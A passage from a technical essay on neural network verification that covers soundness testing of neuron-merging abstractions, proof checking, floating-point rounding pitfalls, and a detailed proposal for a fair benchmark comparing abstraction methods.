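Zhou and colleagues also measured how large a bug has to be before the benchmark reveals it. They made α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT unsound by having them discard a random share of the subproblems created by branch and bound. On the four networks they tried, the first false proof appeared only when the tools discarded at least 38% of the subproblems, so a verifier that skipped a third of them could have passed.

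The 2025 competition used a version of the benchmark with one network and 50 queries, all with false properties. α,β-CROWN, whose team had proposed the benchmark, found all 50 counterexamples. NeuralSAT found 30 and claimed 12 proofs, while CORA found none and claimed 18 proofs.

Kaulen and colleagues' results tables show that these 30 claims earned full points when a counterexample had to violate the property exactly. With a tolerance of one millionth, they received penalties, and CORA's total on this benchmark fell from 180 points to −2,700. The scoring relied on counterexamples submitted by the tools, even though the right answers were known. Kaulen and colleagues planned to look into using known answers in future. CORA's competition entry doesn't mention bucket merging, so its 18 claims are not evidence against that method.

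### What planted counterexamples show about abstraction

To test an abstraction method, we can abstract each SoundnessBench network and run a verifier on the result. Each network has a planted counterexample, so if the verifier reports a proof, either the abstraction or the verifier is wrong. Evaluating the abstract network at the counterexample can show which. If its output there excludes the forbidden behaviour, the abstraction is unsound.

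The absence of false proofs is less informative, because imprecision can hide a bug. Suppose a programming error lowers the abstract network's upper bound by 0.2, while merging raises it by 1. The final bound is still 0.8 too high, so the verifier proves nothing false on this query. The same error could produce a false proof on another query where merging raises the bound by less than 0.2.

The range of the test inputs also affects which errors a check can find. SoundnessBench draws its inputs from between −1 and 1, so unlike digit images without negative pixels, it can expose a tool that ignores category merging's non-negativity condition in the first layer.

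SAT ReLU, another competition benchmark with known answers, can't either, because its inputs lie between 0 and 1. It turns 100 random logical formulas into networks, giving 50 true properties and 50 false ones. Its advantage is that a tool also has to prove the true properties, so it can't do well by always answering "unknown".

### Testing the abstract network directly

A more direct test, which needs no verifier, is to search for inputs that violate the claimed bound. If the abstract network f̂ is meant to give an upper bound on the original network f, f(x) − f̂(x) must never be positive in the region. If the abstraction is meant to give an interval, f(x) must lie inside it for every x. We can search for violations by sampling inputs and evaluating both networks, or by gradient ascent on f(x) − f̂(x).

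In the earlier example of category merging with negative inputs, the original network returned 1.8 at x = −1 and the merged network returned 1.6. The original output exceeds the merged one by −0.2x for every negative x, and the two are equal for every positive x. Each random sample between −1 and 1 therefore has about a 50% chance of exposing the error, while sampling only positive inputs never exposes it.

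A single counterexample refutes a soundness claim, because the claim covers every input. But the test has to check the property actually claimed. If the claim is only that the abstraction's outputs over the whole input region cover the original network's outputs, a mismatch at a single input doesn't contradict it.

Passing the test proves nothing about untested inputs. Suppose a network has 20 inputs, each between 0 and 1, and a bug deletes the neuron ReLU(x₁ + … + x₂₀ − 19) as if it were always off. The neuron is on when the inputs add up to more than 19, and it reaches 1 when they are all 1. This happens in only 1/20! of the input region, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹, so ten million random samples would almost certainly miss it. Following the gradient of the output wouldn't help either, because the neuron has no effect on the output while it is off.

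Testing the neuron's weighted sum instead of the network's output finds this error easily, because the sum rises with every input. It is therefore better to check each deleted neuron against the bounds the method computed for it. ACT, one of the tools in Ladner and colleagues' 2026 competition report, does a similar check for verifiers by running the network on sampled inputs and confirming that the results lie within the computed bounds.

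To prove containment, we would have to cover the whole region, for example with Xiang and Shao's joint network.

### Proofs that a separate program can check

An "unsatisfiable" answer is harder to check than a counterexample, but some verifiers can record a proof that a much simpler program checks. The user then has to trust only the checker. Marabou can produce such a proof as a tree of cases, whose size can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

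These proofs concern the network that the verifier was given. If that network is an abstraction, the user also needs a proof that it covers the original. In their 2025 framework, Elboher and colleagues combine two proofs:

- **Abstraction:** if the query is unsatisfiable for f̂, it is unsatisfiable for f.
- **Verification:** the query is unsatisfiable for f̂.

The two proofs are joined by ordinary logic, which concludes "B" from "A implies B" and "A". Because the proofs are separate, any abstraction method with its own proof rules can work with any verifier that produces proofs. The search can use a faster verifier that doesn't produce proofs. The tool tries to generate the two proofs only when that verifier returns "unsatisfiable", and if it can't, it refines the abstract network and starts again.

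Elboher and colleagues worked out the abstraction proof for bucket merging in CORA. The proof starts with the original network and writes each bias as a zero-width interval, which doesn't change the network. Each merged layer then adds one step, which shows that the new network's output set contains the previous network's output set at every input in the region.

To check a step, the checker confirms that the remaining weights match those of the original network and that the interval added to the next layer equals the deleted neurons' bounds multiplied by their outgoing weights. The printed rule doesn't list the validity of those bounds as a condition, so a checker would also have to verify them, for instance by propagating intervals from the input region.

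For the verification proof, an interval bias can be encoded in Marabou either by replacing the equation for a neuron's weighted sum with two inequalities or by treating the interval as an extra input.

An error in the paper's worked example shows that both proofs must refer to exactly the same abstract network. The abstraction deletes three hidden neurons and correctly replaces them with the interval [−0.55, −0.45]. But the Marabou query uses [−0.05, 0.45], which the paper gives as the range of the whole output.

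On the input (1, 1, 1, 1), the original network returns 0.2, so the remaining neurons must contribute between 0.65 and 0.75. The query therefore allows only outputs between 0.6 and 1.2, which excludes the true output of 0.2. A checker could accept both the abstraction proof and a proof of this query, even though the conclusion about the original network wouldn't follow from them.

The paper describes work in progress without an implementation, and none appears to have followed. Elboher and colleagues expected smaller networks to give smaller proofs but had not yet measured proof size, verification time or checking time.

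Work on proofs from verifiers has moved faster. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports that its best algorithm makes proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average and cuts checking time by 30% to 88%. *PICID* (2025) produces proofs in Alethe, a standard format that existing proof checkers for logical solvers can read.

The checker can have bugs too. Marabou has a built-in checker. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes another, written in Imandra, a language in which programmers can prove the checker itself correct. According to *PICID*, only one checker for neural network proofs has been formally verified, and it doesn't support some basic optimizations that verifiers use, which limits it to small networks.

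Proving a checker correct also guards against false theorems. If its rules allowed category merging without the non-negativity condition, the checker would accept false proofs, but an attempt to prove the rules sound should fail at the merging rule.

Only a few verifiers currently produce proofs, while SoundnessBench can test any tool that supports its networks. Kaulen and colleagues name mandatory proofs for "unsatisfiable" answers as a long-term goal for the competition.

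### When the computer rounds

The theorems in this field mostly treat networks as functions of real numbers, but computers run them in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits. Single precision keeps 24 binary digits, so it can't represent 2²⁴ + 1 and rounds it to 2²⁴. Evaluated from left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. Changing the order to 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in both.

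In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard used this gap to construct adversarial images for networks that had passed verification. They also showed that someone who can change a network's weights or architecture can make CROWN, an incomplete verifier, give wrong results. They recommended that verifiers model rounding in both their own arithmetic and the deployed network's, or that developers use quantized networks, which avoid floating-point arithmetic.

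Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, went further by building networks whose behaviour depends on the machine that runs them. They added a few neurons to an MNIST classifier trained to be robust. In one version, a neuron adds up 512 ones, then adds a large number, such as 2²⁴, and subtracts it again. In single precision, the result is 512. If the computer starts with 2²⁴ instead, rounding removes each 1 as it is added, and the result is 0. The other added neurons make the classifier give wrong answers whenever the result is 0.

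A related version malfunctioned on ordinary software. In PyTorch on a GPU, it classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in batches of ten, but only 0.11% one at a time. The version with 512 ones never malfunctioned in the eight environments that Szász and colleagues tried, but it would with a different order of addition. All ten verifier configurations they tested certified that network as robust on at least some images. All ten also failed on a network whose behaviour depended on numerical precision.

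These networks were deliberately designed to cause verification errors. In an ordinary network, rounding changes the output only slightly, so it matters mainly when a property barely holds or barely fails. Such cases occurred in the 2025 competition, where some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another.

Ladner and colleagues describe a stricter rule for 2026 that requires a counterexample's input to satisfy the query exactly. If its output violates the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool that found it still gets its points, but the counterexample doesn't count against a tool that claims a proof.

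### What outward rounding can guarantee

Many verifiers use outward rounding, which rounds the lower end of every interval down and the upper end up, so the interval always contains the exact real-valued output. An abstraction tool also has to control rounding when it merges neurons. With three significant digits, adding outgoing weights of 1.00 and 0.004 gives 1.00 instead of 1.004, which can push a supposed upper bound below the original output. In category merging, the tool should round the sum up if the merged neuron feeds an increasing neuron, and down if it feeds a decreasing one.

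Szász and colleagues prove that the interval also contains the deployed network's rounded output if the verifier uses the same precision and order of operations as the network. With a different order, the interval may miss that output. For the neuron with 512 ones, adding the ones first involves no rounding, so the interval is [512, 512], which leaves out 0. Starting with 2²⁴ gives [0, 1024], which contains both 0 and 512.

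The order of floating-point operations can depend on the hardware, the software and the batch size, and can vary from run to run. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order with the most extreme result is NP-hard. They expect that practical verifiers will have to assume a lot about the deployment, ideally that the order is fixed and known. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) also addresses robustness under floating-point arithmetic.

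Abstraction makes it harder to match the original network's order of addition, because the abstract network has fewer terms to add. One alternative is a standard error bound that holds for every order. When a computer adds n numbers in single precision, the rounding error is at most about (n − 1) × 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values. For the neuron with 512 ones, the bound is about 1,026, so a verifier using it would have to include 0 among the possible results. For a layer that adds 50 terms with absolute values totalling 100, the bound is about 0.0003. A bucket-merging tool could widen every bias by this bound before computing any others, with a small extra allowance for rounding in the multiplications. The abstract network would then cover the original as deployed in single precision, whatever the order of addition.

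## What would a fair benchmark have to control for?

A fair benchmark would change only the abstraction method. Nobody appears to have run one, so the design below is a proposal, based on problems in the published comparisons and on rules that verification competitions already use.

### Guarantees and properties

Unsound methods look better than they should when they compete with sound ones, because they can report that a property holds without proving it. In the 2025 verification competition, the tool SobolBox estimated a network's extreme outputs by sampling and optimization, and reported that a property held if the estimates stayed within the allowed range. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". Kaulen and colleagues' results still credit SobolBox with 1,122 such properties, more than the 1,074 for the sound tool PyRAT. When the organizers accepted counterexamples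 within a tolerance of one millionth, 382 of the 1,122 counted as wrong.

A benchmark should also control for the scope of the guarantee, since a network built for one input region can usually be smaller than one built for all inputs. It should state the scope next to each result and, for region-specific methods, include the time spent rebuilding the network for each new region.

The choice of properties alone can decide the result, because every sound method proves a property with enough slack between the network's maximum output and the threshold, and none does when the slack is too small. For small networks, we can compute the exact maximum offline and set several thresholds at fixed distances above it. For larger networks, a long offline run can prove an upper bound on the maximum, and any threshold above that bound gives a true property. The slack is then at most the difference between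 the threshold and the highest output an attack finds.

Another option is to build networks so that the property holds by construction, as *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) describes for robustness. One family has perturbation radii from 0.05 to 0.5 and safety margins from 10⁻⁵ to 100, so we can plot a method's proof rate against the margin. But neurons in these networks may merge more or less easily than neurons in trained ones, so the constructed networks should only supplement trained networks.

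Queries should also range from easy to hard, as they do in the 2026 competition's benchmark of robust image classifiers. Ladner and colleagues report that its author sorted trial runs with α,β-CROWN by running time and drew ten queries for each of six networks: two that took up to 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds, and three that timed out. Designers of an abstraction benchmark could do the same, but they should sort the queries with a tool that the benchmark doesn't also use as a back-end. Otherwise they would be choosing queries on which the unabstracted baseline is known to fail.

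### The back-end verifier and its settings

A benchmark that tests each method with its own verifier mostly compares the verifiers. Using the same verifier with different settings causes a similar problem. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) adds a bound-tightening procedure to Marabou. Raising the number of tightening rounds from 1 to 10 let Marabou solve 301 queries instead of 298 but increased the running time by 37%. A method tested with one round would therefore look faster than a method tested with ten, even if their abstract networks were equally good.

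A fair benchmark should also control for whether the solver reuses earlier work. In *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026) warm-start the solver with information it gathered on an earlier, similar query. They changed the perturbation radius, the input or the network between queries, and found that reuse cut running time significantly in most cases. With a warm start, the solver also solved some queries that timed out when it started from scratch. Because a refinement loop produces a series of similar networks, a benchmark should give a warm start to every method or to none.

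A fair benchmark must test each method with more than one back-end, because a method may suit one verifier and not another. The queries must also be hard enough to show differences between the back-ends. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) finds that complete verifiers gain most over incomplete ones, which need less compute, on CIFAR-10 with pixel changes of up to 2/255. On the paper's other benchmarks, incomplete methods often certify most of the images that can be certified.

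### Counting time

The reported runtime should include the time spent building the abstract network, refining it and verifying it. Papers that leave out one of these steps can make almost any method look fast.

Starting the verifier also takes time. Ladner and colleagues measured start-up times between 0.9 and 10.9 seconds for the 2026 tools, including 5.6 seconds for α,β-CROWN. The competition allows for start-up time once per query. A refinement loop that starts α,β-CROWN ten times would spend 56 seconds on start-up, almost half of the 116 seconds allowed for an ACAS Xu query. The loop should keep the verifier running between rounds, or the organizers should subtract the start-up time for every call.

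A fair benchmark also has to account for how many queries share the time spent building an abstract network. If the network takes 60 seconds to build and serves 100 queries, building adds an average of 0.6 seconds to each, but a user with one query has to wait the full minute. A benchmark should report both the time for a single query and the average per query over a batch, with building time included.

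A fair benchmark has to control for how timeouts are counted, because the true running time of a timed-out query is unknown. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* counts each timeout as taking exactly the time limit. Under this common convention, the choice of limit can reverse a ranking. Suppose method A solves nine queries in 10 seconds each and times out on the tenth, while method B solves all ten in 60 seconds each. With a limit of 300 seconds, the averages are 39 seconds for A and 60 for B. With a limit of 1,000 seconds, A's average rises to 109. A plot of the number of queries solved against time avoids this problem, because raising the limit only extends the curves.

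### Counting size

Category merging first splits neurons, which can quadruple the number of hidden neurons before any are merged. If an ACAS Xu network ends up with 150 hidden neurons, that is 50% of the original 300 but only 12.5% of the 1,200 in the split network. The benchmark should always report the final size as a fraction of the original network's hidden neurons.

Even then, neuron counts can be misleading. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights. Halving each hidden layer to 25 neurons leaves 3,375 weights, or 26%, because most weights connect two hidden layers and both layers shrink. The time for interval or zonotope propagation depends largely on the number of weights, while the number of cases in branch and bound depends on the number of unstable neurons. The benchmark should report the number of weights and unstable neurons alongside the total neuron count, and use the same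 bounds for every method to identify unstable neurons.

None of these counts include interval biases. If bucket merging halves every layer of the ACAS Xu network, up to 125 hidden neurons and all five outputs can have an interval bias. A fair benchmark should therefore also report the number of intervals.

### Choosing the networks

Merging works better on redundant networks. Copying every hidden neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies doubles a network's width without changing its output. Several of the merging methods could undo this with no loss of precision, giving a remaining fraction of 50%. Trained networks are rarely this redundant, but Ashok and colleagues' results showed that wide ones come closer. A benchmark that uses only wide networks would therefore overstate how useful merging is on compact ones.

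The scale of the weights also matters. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, leaves the network's output unchanged but can change the result of merging. For example, category merging turns ReLU(x) + ReLU(0.8x) into 2·ReLU(x). If we first rewrite the second neuron as 0.8·ReLU(x), both neurons have an incoming weight of 1, and merging gives 1.8·ReLU(x), which is exact. Rescaling also changes which neurons fall within a bucket's tolerance. The organizers should scale every network by the same convention, for instance so that each neuron's largest incoming weight by magnitude is 1 or −1. A method may rescale the network further if the time this takes counts toward its runtime.

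Training affects how many neurons are stable and how much slack the properties have. The CORA benchmark, which is already part of the competition, trains one architecture, with seven layers of 250 ReLUs, on three image datasets with three training methods each. Comparing networks for the same dataset shows the effect of training while the architecture stays fixed. A fair benchmark would also vary depth and width, each with everything else fixed, because interval errors compound from layer to layer.

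Activation functions are harder to balance. A benchmark with only ReLU networks can include every method, but it doesn't measure bucket merging's ability to handle sigmoid and tanh. Reporting results separately for each activation function would show this advantage without penalizing the other methods on networks they were not designed for.

### Tuning and data

A method tuned on the test queries will look better than one that runs with default settings. An abstraction benchmark should follow the competition's rule that teams fix their settings in advance, and give every method the same computing time for tuning on a practice set. It should also publish results with default settings, since many users will never tune anything.

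Methods that merge neurons by their behaviour on data need sample inputs. The organizers should give all these methods the same set of samples, because a larger set can reveal differences between neurons that a smaller one misses. The set should not include any inputs from the test queries.

To stop developers from fitting a method to particular queries, the organizers can release the program that generates them and keep the random seed secret until everyone has submitted. Some competition benchmarks already come with such programs. Small networks are quick to train, so the organizers can also train new ones from random weights. SMT-COMP, a competition for solvers of logical formulas, scrambles the formulas so that solvers can't recognize them. Shuffling the neurons within each layer would disguise networks in the same way.

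### The protocol

1. Sort the methods by guarantee. Sound methods enter the main comparison. Clustering and LiNNA can join if they come with a proven error bound for the whole region, and the clock includes the time to compute it.
2. Check each implementation for soundness with planted counterexamples and a direct search for inputs that violate the claimed bound. A method that fails has to be repaired before its results count.
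3. Build abstract networks at several fixed sizes, without letting the method stop early or refine.
4. Run every abstract network through the same two or three back-ends with the same settings.
5. Run the baselines on the same queries.
6. Run each method once more as its developers intended, with its own refinement loop, and record the total time.

A benchmark should compare methods at fixed sizes because refinement loops can stop at different sizes. One method might stop at 30% of the neurons and another at 60%, and the results wouldn't show which is more precise at the same size.

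The original network is the most important baseline, because an abstraction that proves less and takes longer than verifying the original has no practical value. Exact merging of stable neurons is a harder baseline to beat. It loses no precision, so an over-approximating method is worth using only if it can produce a smaller network or reaches the same size faster.

Comparing a method with random merging shows whether it chooses its neurons well. Random merging keeps the method's merge rule, and therefore its soundness, but picks the neurons at random. For category merging, it would pick random pairs within a category, and for bucket merging it would delete random neurons and keep their intervals. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* includes a similar test, which runs Marabou with the full method and with a random variant. If random merging does as well as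 the published selection rule, that rule adds nothing to the precision, which comes from the merge operation.

For each back-end, the main result is a curve of properties proved against size. Every method runs on the same queries, so we can also compare methods query by query. Suppose A proves 150 of 240 properties and B proves 140. If A proves everything that B does and ten more, the difference is convincing, because two equally good methods would produce a split as uneven as 10 to 0 only about once in 500 times. But if A alone proves 50 properties and B alone proves 40, equally good methods would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in three. These figures assume that the properties are independent, but properties of the same network are not, so a careful analysis would resample whole networks.

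### A plan with numbers

A first round could use only fully connected ReLU networks trained on MNIST:

| Factor | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Category, interval-weight and bucket merging, each with its own selection rule and with random selection | 6 |
| Network | 50 or 200 neurons per layer, three or six layers, three training methods | 12 |
| Size | 75%, 50%, 25% and 10% of the original's hidden neurons | 4 |
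| Properties per network | Five input regions with four thresholds each | 20 |
| Back-end | Zonotopes, mixed-integer programming, α,β-CROWN | 3 |

The six methods need 6 × 12 × 4 × 20 = 5,760 runs per back-end. The original network and exact merging have no sizes to vary, so they add 2 × 12 × 20 = 480, for a total of 6,240.

With a limit of 120 seconds per run, the two complete back-ends need at most 416 hours. Zonotopes are much faster. Ladner and Althoff's verifier took about a second per image on a network of the largest size in this plan. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal found that a single random grouping can be unusually good or bad, so we can use this speed to repeat the random merging four more times with zonotopes. This adds 11,520 runs and brings the total time for all zonotope runs to about five hours.

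The total is at most 421 hours, just under three times the 147.5 hours that the 2026 competition's time limits allowed for a single tool to attempt every query. Split across ten machines, it would take at most about 42 hours. The competition's organizers have also released their evaluation platform, which runs submissions the same way on a laboratory's own server, so nobody would have to write one from scratch.

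The time limit is the weak point of the plan. On the hard ACAS Xu queries in the first experiments with category merging, the median time was over 1,000 seconds even with abstraction, so a limit of 120 seconds would have missed most of the gain. But giving just two properties per network an hour per run would add up to 1,248 hours with the two complete back-ends, three times the rest of the plan. A sensible compromise is to run the short plan first and use the long limit only for the methods and sizes that did well.

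### Writing an abstract network in a standard format

Testing many methods with many verifiers requires a common file format. Category merging produces an ordinary ReLU network, which can be stored in an ONNX file. Bucket merging produces a network whose biases are intervals, which don't fit into an ONNX file because the format stores each bias as a number and has no type for intervals.

ONNX can store the earlier bucket-merged network, ReLU(x) + [0, 0.2], though, if we turn each interval bias into an extra input. The network then becomes ReLU(x) + p, with p between 0 and 0.2. A query on this network is satisfiable if some x and p produce a forbidden output, which is what we want to rule out. If the verifier finds a counterexample, we drop p and run x through the original network.

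The older version of VNN-LIB, the language for properties, assumes one network with a single input tensor (an array of numbers), so x and p have to share the array and the network has to separate them again. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, allow several inputs. Leaving out the line that gives the version, the query for "y is at most 0.6" could read:

```
(declare-network abstract
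  (declare-input X real [1])
  (declare-input P real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] -0.1))
(assert (<= X[0] 0.3))
(assert (>= P[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= P[0] 0.2))
(assert (> Y[0] 0.6))
```

The type "real" lets the verifier treat the network as a function of real numbers, as the theorems about merging do. With a type such as float32, the query would be about the rounded computation.

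The extra inputs can slow some verifiers down. The halved ACAS Xu network would have up to 135 inputs instead of 5. PyRAT can split the input region on small networks, which works well with 5 inputs but badly with 135, so a verifier that does this should split only the original inputs. Marabou can avoid the extra inputs by using the pairs of inequalities that Elboher and colleagues describe. Since the encoding can affect the running time, the benchmark should use one fixed encoding for each back-end.

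Interval weights are harder because they multiply unknown values. VNN-LIB 2.0 can express them because its queries can refer to hidden neurons. Suppose a merged neuron has the value h, which is never negative, and an outgoing weight between 2 and 4. We can add an input q for its contribution and require that 2h ≤ q ≤ 4h. Every connection needs its own q, so linking two adjacent layers of ten merged neurons takes 100 extra inputs. Tools may declare that they don't support conditions on hidden neurons, and in 2026 they fell back on the older format when they didn't recognize parts of the new one. Mixed-integer programming can handle these constraints directly, which is one reason to include it among the back-ends.

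VNN-LIB 2.0 can also express some soundness checks. For an upper bound, a query can give both networks the same input and check whether the original's output can exceed the abstract network's. The format can't express the check for interval biases, which is whether there is an input x for which no choice of biases p from the intervals reproduces the original output. Expressing "no choice of p" requires a quantifier, and VNN-LIB 2.0 doesn't have any.

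ONNX has no formal definition of what a network file computes. In 2024, a working group began writing one for part of the language, but by 2026 it had not announced a release date. Roy and colleagues define VNN-LIB 2.0 separately from any version of ONNX, so a benchmark has to record the versions of both. The original and abstract networks should also use the same ONNX version, because a verifier that receives files in different versions is supposed to report an error.

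### Objections to a common benchmark

Total time is what matters to users who want to verify one network with one tool today, and the last step of the protocol measures it. But total times don't show which part of a tool is responsible for an improvement, as with the gains that Cohen and colleagues attributed to a raised threshold. They also go out of date quickly, because verifiers change every year. Curves for several back-ends give a better idea of whether a method will still help with the next verifier.

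The objection that some methods can't be separated from their verifier is harder to answer. Bucket merging, for example, saves time by shrinking each layer just before the zonotope reaches it. Ladner and Althoff provide a way to export the reduced network, but exporting gives up part of the time saved. The exported network also depends on the zonotopes' bounds, and another verifier might have computed tighter ones. The benchmark could supply the same precomputed bounds to every method that needs them, and test bucket merging both as an exported network and inside its own verifier. Residual reasoning, which reuses parts of a failed search, can't be exported and belongs only in the test of complete tools.

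Developers can also tune their methods to any fixed benchmark. Secret seeds and new networks make this harder, but then scores from different years are not comparable. Ladner and colleagues' ideas for future competitions include both less tuning and better tracking of progress. One set of queries can't serve both aims, so the benchmark needs a public set that never changes and a new set for each ranking. It matters, too, who chooses the queries. In 2025, the α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped to propose seven of the 22 benchmarks that Kaulen and colleagues describe. For some of these, the team removed queries that a basic version of its own method could solve. This is a reasonable way to avoid easy queries, but an abstraction benchmark would be more convincing if its designers had no method in the comparison.

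The most serious objection to abstraction is that it may no longer be worth using now that verifiers run branch and bound on GPUs. In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the queries in the regular track, apparently without merging any neurons. A GPU processes many neurons at once, so a smaller layer may save little time. Merging neurons also loosens the bounds, which can force the verifier to consider more cases. If merging cut the time per case by 30% but the proof needed 50% more cases, the total time would rise by 5%.

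α,β-CROWN still timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 queries in the trial runs for the 2026 benchmark of robust image classifiers. At 1,000 seconds each, those queries took about 832 hours. Reducing the number of cases can help. In 2025, the α,β-CROWN team reported that a new technique for discarding cases and tightening bounds could cut running times by more than half on one control problem. Merging could also reduce the number of cases, since it often leaves fewer unstable neurons to split, but only if the abstract network stays precise enough. No published experiment appears to have tested this with a current GPU verifier, so the plan includes α,β-CROWN as one of its back-ends.
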